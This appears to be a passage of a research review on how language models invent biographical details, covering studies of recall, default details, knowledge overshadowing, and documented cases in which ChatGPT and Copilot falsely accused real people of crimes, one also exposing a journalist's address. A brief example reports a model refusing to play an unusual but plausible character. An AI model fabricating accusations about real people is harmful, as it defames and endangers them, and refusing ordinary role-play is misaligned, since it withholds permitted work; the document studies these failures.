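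To separate the two, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Let P(v) be the probability of answer v normally, and Q(v) its probability with the name blocked. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both with their average M(v):

change = ½ Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / M(v)] + ½ Σ Q(v) ln [Q(v) / M(v)]

M(v) = ½ [P(v) + Q(v)]

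The result is zero if the name makes no difference and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of Chicago from 60% to 2%, while the other cities keep their relative shares. The result is then about 0.23. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of Portland from 10% to 9%, the result is about 0.0001.

Cheang and colleagues called a false answer *associated* if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and an unassociated answer may still depend a little on the name. These categories differ from the ones used so far. Default details should usually be unassociated and borrowed ones associated, but a name-cued detail such as Budapest could be either. The researchers left out citizenship because models can often guess it from superficial patterns.

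They put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Type of answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated fabrication | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated fabrication | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

The proportions depended strongly on the person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated fabrications, 1% were associated fabrications and 5% were correct. For the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. Associated fabrications therefore made up about 1% of errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular, so most errors were unassociated in both.

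The activations fit the recall pathway. For LLaMA's unassociated fabrications, the vectors at the name were up to about 5% shorter than for correct answers, and the name contributed less to the last token. The last-token vectors for different people also stayed more alike. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 means the vectors point the same way) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated fabrications. As the hypothesis predicts, the model processed questions about different people in much the same way when it had little information to recall about them.

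The model also spread its probability over many possible answers in these cases. That is closer to reproducing a population's distribution than to confidently choosing a different false answer for each name. But the study supports only part of the hypothesis, because it didn't check whether the invented fathers and birth dates were typical.

### Which people are the harder case

Cheang and colleagues next tested how well five signals could distinguish fabrications from correct answers. Three came from the model's activations, and for these they trained classifiers on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 fabrications. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

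| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Person's page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

For LLaMA, the scores were 0.86–0.93 for unassociated fabrications and 0.48–0.69 for associated ones. The gap for attention is partly built in, because the researchers used attention to define the categories. But comparing five sampled answers to the same question, which doesn't rely on activations, gave a similar gap, with scores of about 0.84 and 0.62 respectively. All these signals seem to reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the person, which it may do even when its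 answer is false.

Fine-tuning also failed to teach the model to tell associated fabrications from facts. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated fabrications, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated fabrications, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. That was close to the 29.5% it refused among new questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers instead trained it to refuse questions that had produced associated fabrications, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

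In this study, models fabricated the most about the least-known people, but those fabrications were also the easiest to detect and to train away. The harder case is a person, sometimes a famous one, whose name a model associates with something but whose birthplace or degree it has not learned. Brzezinka found that small Polish models often identified well-known athletes correctly and then invented achievements for them, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. For those athletes, no signal from the models' activations reliably separated true answers from false ones.

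Most of these tests used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the two models in Cheang and colleagues' main tests had not been through post-training that might teach them to abstain. The people in the study also had entries in Wikidata, so even the least popular were better documented than many people are. Larger models learn facts about less well-known people, so a leading model may have learned some facts about someone who is completely unknown to LLaMA-3-8B. That person would then belong to the harder case.

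## Do invented biographies follow templates?

Researchers have to examine what models write to find out whether invented details are typical, because a model's activations don't show this. Invented biographies might include the same kinds of detail, such as a doctorate and an award. They might also repeat specific details, so that everyone receives the same award. The evidence is stronger for shared kinds of detail. Repeated specifics are most obvious when a model invents a whole person, and harder to find when it writes about a real one, perhaps because the model has often learned something about that person.

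### One professor and 33 models

In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) tested models on his own life. Monperrus is a computer science professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm who is not widely known and has no known namesakes. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every reply himself.

The abstract lists 29 models and reports no errors for the whole GPT-5 family, but the full table has 33 models and shows two errors for GPT-5.1. In the table, 13 models made no errors, and the other 20 made at least 96 in total. Kimi K2 made eight, Grok 4 made nine, and the open model gpt-oss-20b made ten or more. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

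Some models may have avoided errors by writing less. GPT-5 nano made no errors and gave the shortest reply, about an eighth as long as the longest, from gpt-oss-20b. At least six of the 13 error-free models used first-person phrases such as "I don't have", which suggests that some of them declined to give certain details.

The next table sorts many of the errors by slot.

| Slot | False values | Truth |
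|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1978 (two models) | 1981 |
| Year of doctorate | 2007 (three models), 2009 (two models) | 2008 |
| University of doctorate | Lille, Bordeaux | Rennes 1 |
| Thesis topic | Aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging, program analysis | Model-driven software engineering |
| Postdoctoral post | McGill, Inria, Lille, Rennes, Gothenburg | TU Darmstadt |
| Other employers | Bordeaux, Paris-Saclay, EPFL | Never worked there |
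| Research group | STAMP, ASE, SOFT, SWIT, AI4SE | None of these |
| Software tools | GenProg (two models), PAR, Genet, Javalanche, Spector, RepairThemAll, AstOrGen | Astor, among others |
| Awards | European Research Council grant (three models), ACM Distinguished Scientist, best-paper awards | None of these |

Most of these slots also appear in the journal biographies that Hyland and Tse coded. Both accurate and false replies followed this genre template. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no errors, and it arranged its reply under headings such as "Research Contributions" and "Professional Service".

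Most of the false values are close to the true ones or are typical honours. All five models that gave the wrong year for the doctorate were off by one year. The wrong universities are mostly French, like the right one, and the wrong thesis topics would all suit a software researcher.

The nearly correct dates probably reflect partial information. Today's professors finished their doctorates over several decades, so five models guessing from Monperrus's profession alone would be unlikely to all give dates within a year of 2008. The models may have estimated the date from his early papers. Similarly, in the formula for human memory, a faint trace brings an estimate closer to the truth without making it exact.

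The awards look more like defaults. The European Research Council (ERC) funds leading researchers in Europe, and the ACM, an association for computing professionals, gives its Distinguished Scientist title to established members. A successful professor in Stockholm could easily have both. Several of the tools, by contrast, are borrowed details. Other researchers wrote GenProg, a real program for repairing software bugs, and Monperrus's former students created RepairThemAll. Grok 3's "AstOrGen" seems to be a garbled version of Astor, which Monperrus did write.

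Different models rarely invented the same false detail. Five models each made up a different research group, although every name came with an acronym, and four models each gave a different thesis topic. Monperrus set the temperature to zero where he could, so each reply should be close to the model's most likely one. Apparently, there is no research group or thesis topic that all the models default to.

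A single model could still have its own default. To check, someone would have to send it the same prompt with many other professors' names and count how many of its answers say the professor received an ERC grant. Monperrus also has far more text online than most people, so he is closer to someone whose name a model partly recognises than to Ilona Tarcsafi.

### Famous, nonexistent and ordinary people

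Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, covered many more people but asked only for single attributes. They tested eight models on 50 attributes, from eye colour to employer, for 100 famous people and 100 nonexistent people whose names they made by recombining common first names and surnames.

For each attribute, they gave the model a sentence that ended with a fragment, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and told it to correct the last word. They repeated this with up to five wordings and 20 random fragments, and ranked the answers mainly by how often each came up. They measured confidence by how strongly the answers converged on one value.

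For most models, confidence was clearly higher for famous names than for nonexistent ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also gave mostly correct birth dates for famous people, which they could hardly have guessed. High confidence did not always mean that an answer was correct, however. Staufer and Morehouse describe three ways in which models went wrong:

- **Fixed default answers.** Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada, for phone numbers. Other defaults included "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation.
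- **Base-rate answers.** Asked how many people someone had killed, models answered "0" about 80% of the time.
- **Overreading of names.** Models inferred attributes from a name or a place without any other evidence.

The base-rate answers fit the hypothesis that models fill gaps with typical details. The answer "ambidextrous" does not, because only about 1% of people are ambidextrous. A detail can therefore be very common in a model's output but rare in the population. The test may have encouraged that answer, because a random fragment such as "Am" or "Ab" is easier to turn into "ambidextrous" than into "right-handed".

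*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same project, reports that confident defaults were most evident for nonexistent names, as the hypothesis predicts for people with no documents. Ministral 8B was an exception because it spread its answers for nonexistent names almost evenly over many values, with no clear default.

Staufer and Morehouse then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three attributes, entered the true values and judged the results. GPT-4o's top answer was correct 45% of the time. The table shows some of the attributes and the share of participants who said the information was online.

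| Attribute | Participants | Correct | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Handedness | 17 | 6% | 0% |

### Why a correct answer may be a guess

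Staufer and Morehouse highlight that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes. One is the number of people killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of eight participants. Zero is an easy guess about almost anyone, although models sometimes produce false criminal accusations. Another is awards received, which only three participants tested.

For a single answer, the no-knowledge baseline is the share of people with the most common value, so a model can pass 60% whenever one value is common enough. About 62% of the participants were men, so answering "male" for everyone would have been right about 62% of the time. GPT-4o's 94% needs more information than that, but a first name usually supplies it. When the name is visible, the baseline becomes:

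best accuracy with a name = Σ (share of people with this kind of name × share of them with its most common value)

Suppose half the participants have Polish names and half have Portuguese names, and 95% of each group speak the matching language. A model that guesses each participant's language from their name will be right 95% of the time, compared with about half the time if it gives the same best answer for everyone. It needs only general knowledge of names to do this, not documents about the participants.

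Participants' reports about their names suggest that GPT-4o relied on names in this way. Its answers were right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was slightly lower for people who described their name as rare (46%) than for those who described it as common (50%), even though a rare name should help a model that has memorised facts about a person, because fewer other people share it.

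Accuracy was almost twice as high for details that participants had seen or put online (61%) as for other details (32%). Memorization could explain the gap, but the two groups contain different attributes. Sex, for example, is easy to guess and usually online. Occupations and degrees were online for more than 80% of the people who tested them, but GPT-4o rarely got them right. In this study, accuracy seems to have depended more on how easy a detail was to guess than on whether it was online.

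Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't simply guessing the most common value, because it also did fairly well on less common ones, such as blue eyes. A model that answered "brown" for everyone would get all blue-eyed people wrong. They call this analysis exploratory and say they can't fully rule out that the model used clues from names. Many names suggest a region, and blue eyes are much more common in some parts of Europe than in others.

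The test may also have revealed part of the answer. Besides the 20 random fragments, GPT-4o received the first two letters of the participant's true answer. Because the random fragments always contained a vowel, a blue-eyed participant's test could include "Bl" but not "Br" for brown, and a brown-eyed participant's test the reverse. Only about one prompt in 21 contained the true fragment, and the researchers adjusted the scores for what the model would answer about an unnamed person. It is unclear how much of the advantage remained.

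GPT-4o did worse on handedness than a sensible guess would have. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so answering "right-handed" for all 17 participants who tested this attribute would probably have been correct for about 15 of them. GPT-4o was correct for one, apparently because its default answer was a bad one.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from an answer alone whether a model memorised a record, inferred a detail from clues or relied on how common the detail is. The same is true of correct answers in the memory experiments.

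### Details that suit the genre

Some invented details come more from the kind of text a model is writing than from the kind of person it is writing about. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of seven linked facts centred on a person, such as a birth date and a sport. They asked it to turn each set into text without adding information. Each of the 70 sets had three versions. The first contained real facts, the second replaced the people, places and dates with other real ones, and the third replaced them with invented ones.

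The model added unsupported information to 31 of the 210 texts. Four of them said without support that the person was "survived by" relatives, such as a wife or a son, which is a stock phrase from obituaries. If the facts include a death and a son, an obituary would normally say that the son outlived the parent, but the son may have died first. Other additions also made a list of facts read more like a life story, such as when the model put a person's jobs in an order that the facts did not give.

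Additions were about equally common in all three versions, with 12 in the texts about real facts, 10 in those with swapped facts and 9 in those with invented ones. A model can't have learned anything about a person who was invented for the experiment, so it does not seem to need knowledge of the individual to make this kind of error. Four cases are too few to show how often obituary phrases appear, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. But because the model was told to add nothing, these cases are stronger evidence than inventions in a task that encourages them.

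Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, studied texts that do invite invention. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, such as an occupation and a hobby. They then asked the models to write a dating profile, describe the user's apartment, choose a birthday gift and do three other personal tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims about the users by category. A human annotator agreed with its choice for 90% of a sample of 400 claims.

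On average, 26% of the claims restated the facts, about 32% were reasonable inferences from them, 10.5% relied on a stereotype about the user's occupation or demographic group, and 31% had no basis. Unsupported claims, which include both the stereotyped and the baseless ones, made up 27% to 59% of the total depending on the task. The share was low for concrete requests such as the gift and high for imaginative ones such as the apartment.

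Baseless details were three times as common as stereotyped ones, but this doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the three facts supported a claim, not whether the claim was typical. In one of the researchers' examples, a model places a software engineer in a modern minimalist apartment. That detail could count as baseless and still be what the model writes for most software engineers. To find out, someone would have to compare the invented apartments with one another and with the homes of real engineers.

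Another result fits the hypothesis better. The fictional users included 50 who matched common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 50 who defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Unsupported claims made up 45% of the text about the first group and 37% about the second, and the share was higher for the first group in all 12 models. An unusual fact may make it harder for a model to continue with a standard description.

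Such expectations can even stop a model from describing someone unusual. In an example from *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model declined to play an accountant with no education and a volatile personality because these traits seemed to conflict with the job, though such people may well exist.

### A memoir with invented scenes

Heather Renze's *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* examines a much longer text about one real person, Renze herself. In 2025 she used several ChatGPT models to draft a book of 366 daily entries about her life, each telling a personal story and drawing a lesson from it. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. The models did not receive Renze's memoirs or other records.

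A year later, a Claude-based system compared the main scene of every entry with those records and could confirm only 12. Of the other 354, it rated 227 as invented scenes in real settings, 108 as unconnected to the record, and 19 as contradicting it. Most of the confirmed scenes were about Renze's public career or stories she had told publicly for years, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee.

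Some false claims recurred on several days, and a few of them resemble true facts about Renze. She had lived on a sailboat, and the entries described her as an ocean sailor. They also described a car accident in her adulthood, whereas she had survived one as a teenager. They exaggerated her role at Evernote and mentioned children she does not have. Children are an obvious default detail for an adult's memoir. The other claims look more like true facts exaggerated to make better stories, though the record doesn't show how the models got information about the boat or the accident.

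Some of the 354 unconfirmed scenes may have happened, since many real events leave no record, so the figure is not a fabrication rate. The template also required a story every day, whether or not the model had information about a real one. The audit therefore shows what models write when they must produce an anecdote, but it can't show how often they would invent one when answering a factual question.

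Another weakness is that models produced nearly all the ratings. Renze ruled on only four disputed points herself. Two other models each rated a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original ratings in 95% and 98% of cases on whether a scene was confirmed, but in only 63% and 82% on which of the four categories it belonged to. One model put 43% of its sample in the category of invented scenes in real settings, and the other put 82% there. Most disagreements arose because the instructions never defined a "setting". For example, if an entry has Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote, the employer is real, but raters could disagree about whether that makes the scene partly real.

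Renze also repeated the experiment with newer models on 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 received the same kind of inputs as the original models. In a third version, GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from the records, with instructions to use only confirmed material and to say when it did not know. Two new model raters, who could not see which version an entry came from, gave these ratings:

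| Entries | Confirmed | Real setting, invented scene | No connection to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries from 2025 | 1 | 16 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 without records | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without records | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 with records | 10 | 26 | 24 |

The records helped, but 50 of the 60 entries still had no confirmed scene. As in Wang and Song's experiment, supplied text could help only with what it mentioned, and probably few excerpts contained a story that suited a particular quotation. The request for a daily anecdote may also have outweighed the instruction to admit ignorance.

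The new ratings also weaken the claim that most of the original inventions had real settings. In the first audit, 62% of all entries fell into that category, compared with 16 of 60 (27%) in this one. The later rater worked from retrieved excerpts instead of the full records, which may explain part of the difference. We can be more confident that nearly every entry had the same form, a personal scene followed by a lesson, and that the records supported very few of the scenes.

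### People who do not exist

When a model invents a person from scratch, it has no facts about the individual to override its defaults. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and GPT models to create fictional experts, using 30 prompts for single experts and 30 for pairs. The prompts covered many fields, from marine biology to ancient Rome. The table shows the highest rates in each model family.

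| Family | Most common expert | Share of single prompts | Most common partner | Share of pair prompts with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | – |

No real profession is this uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have given the name Aris Thorne a very high probability, because Brzozowski and Chung sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. Sampling at that temperature also rules out greedy decoding as the reason.

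The names probably come more from fiction than from lists of real scientists. Brzozowski and Chung cite an analysis that found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from science-fiction datasets. They suggest that fine-tuning on stories may have strengthened the pairs. Because the prompts asked for fictional people, a name from a novel is a reasonable answer. The result therefore doesn't show that models fill gaps in real biographies with equally narrow defaults.

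Default names also change between versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of the single-expert replies from Claude Sonnet 4, but only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6 and 10% of those from Opus 4.7. Elena Rodriguez, an earlier default, had already become less common. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by the developer, although changes in the training data could also have caused it.

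Some of these names have since appeared in records that look factual. On Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers had searched by journal, not by name. A model later trained on these records could describe Vasquez's publications by repeating false information it had learned, which would not strictly be fabrication.

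Each model family has its own favourite names, but models from different families can still agree on what an invented fact should look like. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models make up concepts in 17 college subjects, write multiple-choice questions about them and choose the "correct" answers. Other models then tried to answer the questions without further information. Because the concepts were invented, these models had no facts to draw on, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

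On average, the models chose the intended answer 54% of the time. The rate rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the answering models never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. In many questions based on a paragraph, the intended answer was the longest, but always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86%. An older model, GPT-NeoX 20B, did not show the effect.

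These questions concerned concepts, and a follow-up test used short stories, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about biographies. The models also only had to pick the intended answer from four options, and a model that can do that might never have produced the answer unaided. Models could therefore agree that a false biography is plausible even though each would have written a different one, much as five models gave Monperrus five different research groups.

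## Why are people credited with other people's lives and crimes?

Attributing a detail of one person's life to another usually does little harm, as when two models credited Martin Monperrus with other researchers' software. In a few documented cases, however, a chatbot has accused someone of another person's crimes or of a crime that never happened.

### Common facts that displace rare ones

A fact that is common in the training text can displace a similar but rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In one, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on scaling laws. In another, a Qwen model was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The word "African" should have excluded Bengio,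 but it had too little effect because the rest of the question fits him so well.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of statements that shared some of their words but had different answers, and put one of them into the training text more often. They then compared two rates:

R = H / C

H is how often the model answers the rare statement's question with the common statement's answer. C is how often it gives that same answer to the common statement's question, where it is correct. If R is 0, the rare fact is safe, and if R is 1, the words that distinguish the two questions make no difference. Over the range they tested, R followed a simple law:

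R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The researchers trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens, with P between 2 and 100. The fitted lines predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

Suppose, for example, that the engineer Ilona Tarcsafi shares her name with a better-known violinist, and that the training text describes an award for each of them in similar words. Take α = 0.3 with logarithms to base 10, and P₀ = 1. These constants are invented. If the model names the violinist's award correctly 90% of the time, the law gives these results:

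| Statements about the violinist for each one about the engineer | R | How often the engineer gets the violinist's award |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 54% |

Because the law is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of statements about the engineer lowers R by 0.09, so going from one statement to two helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The line can't continue indefinitely. With these constants, R would pass 1 at a ratio of about 2,150, and the model would then give the violinist's award to the engineer more often than to the violinist.

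R also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the question. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when placed in Schrödinger's box, but answered 50% when the question described the rest of the apparatus at length. A model may likewise confuse an obscure engineer with a famous one when only one word in a long question distinguishes them.

Larger models also had a higher R, which is surprising because they can learn rarer facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more, so that a rare fact merges into a common one. But their strings were random and built to overlap, while real biographies offer many other clues. Nobody has yet shown that larger models transfer details from one real person to another more often.

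### Are the wrong answers more popular?

If common facts displace rare ones, wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* by asking six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and its association with the subject by how many Wikipedia articles mention both. The table shows medians for the questions that ChatGPT (here GPT-3.5 Turbo) got wrong.

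| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of ChatGPT's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Articles mentioning the subject and the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Articles mentioning the subject and ChatGPT's answer | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Distinct answers as a share of all errors | 79% | 82% | 13% |

The wrong birthplaces fit the prediction best. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a small number of well-known cities, so these errors look like default details. But when it got directors wrong, it mostly named different people from one error to the next, and they were typically less popular than the real directors.

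The five other models gave similar results. Their wrong birthplaces were more popular than the right ones in 69–79% of cases. Their wrong directors and performers were more popular than the right ones in 44–64% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if popularity had no effect. Only 5–16% of these wrong names appeared alongside the film or song more often than the right one did. Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be either more popular or more closely associated with the subject, but their figures support this much better for birthplaces than for directors and performers.

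Association was more clearly linked to confidence. When ChatGPT named the wrong director or performer, it gave the answer a higher probability if more articles mentioned that person together with the film or song. The partial correlations, which control for popularity, were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The tendency was weaker in the other models and largely disappeared for birthplaces. This agrees with the finding that associated fabrications are the hardest to tell from facts. All these results are correlations, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for training text that the researchers couldn't inspect.

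### Two similar scientists

A newer experiment suggests that fame matters even less. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, paired scientists with very similar careers and had Gemini write a description that fit both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One of the 2,925 questions described a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won a Nobel Prize. The model being tested had to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer was Witten.

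Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because Gemini helped write the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong, so the difficulty lay in recalling the relevant fact and using it.

The models could often supply that fact when asked directly. Hu and colleagues also asked them, in separate conversations, whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize and whether Witten had. Depending on the model, 36–80% of the errors involved pairs for which it had answered both questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been luck, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

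Fame did not explain the errors. The researchers scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia article. All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one.

| Model | Errors when the wrong candidate was more famous | Errors in the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
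| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations between a person and an attribute, such as an award, an institution or a field. A model that strongly connects Einstein with relativity may name him even when the description is of a physicist who did not formulate it. They infer this from the pattern of errors and could not count how often the training text linked each scientist to each attribute.

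### How the findings fit together

The experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate fame from association. In the overshadowing law, P compares how often two statements appear in the training text, and the fame of the people in them matters only indirectly. Suppose 10,000 pages mention physicist A and 20 of those mention a certain medal, while 500 pages mention physicist B and 200 of those mention the medal. A is 20 times as famous, but the text links B to the medal ten times as often. A question about the medal should therefore make a model more likely to name B.

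The tasks also differ. To name a film's director, a model has to recall a name, and well-known names are easier to recall. In the test with scientists, the prompt supplied both names, so being well known no longer gave a name that advantage. Fame may even have helped the models avoid mistakes, because they have usually learned more about a famous candidate, including the fact that rules the candidate out. In support of this, when a model knew only one of the two relevant facts, it made more errors if the missing fact was the one that excluded the wrong candidate.

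This is an interpretation, since no experiment has varied fame and association independently for real people. If it is right, the colleague whose patent a model credits to Tarcsafi need not be famous. The training text would only have to connect the colleague with fault-detecting relays more strongly than it connects Tarcsafi with them.

### False accusations

Associations of this kind could explain some false accusations, but there are at least three possible explanations:

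- **A template.** The model has begun a crime report or a summary of a lawsuit, and fills in the details that such texts usually contain.
- **A name that appears near crimes.** The person reported on a crime or exposed it, and the model makes them the culprit.
- **The wrong person or page.** The model confuses two people with the same name, or misreads a page that a search has returned.

All the accusations against the people described below are false, and each case fits the explanations differently.

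#### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year sentence. The reply also placed the boys' bodies in a pond near their home in Trondheim.

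Some of the details were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and according to the complaint, the real age gap between them is very similar to the invented one.

The template explanation fits best. The reply opens by calling Holmen a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event", then gives the victims, place, date, conviction and sentence in the order of a news story. It ends with a shocked community and a remark about mental health. The opening may have determined much of the rest. Very few Norwegian fathers commit murder, but a crime is one of the few things that puts a private citizen's full name in the national news. Once the model had written that an unknown man was in the news, a crime became a fairly typical continuation.

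The other explanations have little support. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between Holmen's name and any murder case. A misread web page is also unlikely, because ChatGPT only later began searching the web for information about people. It then stopped accusing him, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

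No one has explained why the invented story included true details. Suppose one Norwegian in 25 comes from Trondheim and one father in 40 has exactly three sons. An invented story would then match both facts by chance about one time in 1,000. ChatGPT has so many users that it may well have produced such a match, and someone whose own details appeared in the story would be especially likely to complain.

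The earlier conversation may also have supplied them. The Decoder reports that Holmen had already asked about his brother in the same chat, and that noyb has not published the whole exchange. The question itself did not suggest a crime, but an earlier message might have. noyb told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but it shared no evidence. The Decoder tried five chatbots and got no such accusation from any.

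noyb filed the complaint in March 2025 under the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still lists the case as pending 20 months after filing.

#### Martin Bernklau

Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on trials in Tübingen for years. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes how he entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 to see how it presented his articles. Copilot falsely replied that he had escaped from a psychiatric institution, abused children and swindled bereaved people. In a broadcast report hosted on alugha, Bernklau reads out another version, which describes him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker.

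The crimes were real, but other people committed them. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* identifies those people as defendants whose trials Bernklau had covered. Copilot mixed the crimes with accurate information about him. According to Futurism, it gave his full address and phone number and offered directions to his home.

Bernklau's case is the clearest example of a name that appears near crimes because the person wrote about them. A court report has the journalist's name at the top and the defendant's acts below, sometimes without the defendant's full name. Bernklau's prompt didn't mention crime, so that subject came from his own work. Copilot also searches the web, so it may have misread his articles as it answered instead of relying on an association in its weights. The published answers don't show which happened.

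Prosecutors in Tübingen rejected his criminal complaint because no human had written the claims. Microsoft removed the answers, but they soon reappeared.

#### Brian Hood

Hood, then a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, learned in 2023 that ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. He had worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank and told the authorities that people there were bribing foreign officials, and he was never charged.

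The scandal, the employer and Hood's connection with both were true, and only his role was wrong. Articles about the affair put his name close to words such as "bribes" and "prison", and such stories feature culprits more often than whistleblowers. In one exchange that the press published, the user asked what part Hood had played in the scandal, so the prompt supplied the topic and may have implied wrongdoing. The error can be explained without supposing that the model confused him with someone of the same name.

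Hood's lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, but he dropped the plan in early 2024.

#### Jonathan Turley and Mark Walters

Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* mentions two other false accusations by ChatGPT. One was of sexual harassment, against Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. The other, of fraud and embezzlement, matches the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who discusses gun rights. In both cases, the user had asked for a kind of text that requires an accused person.

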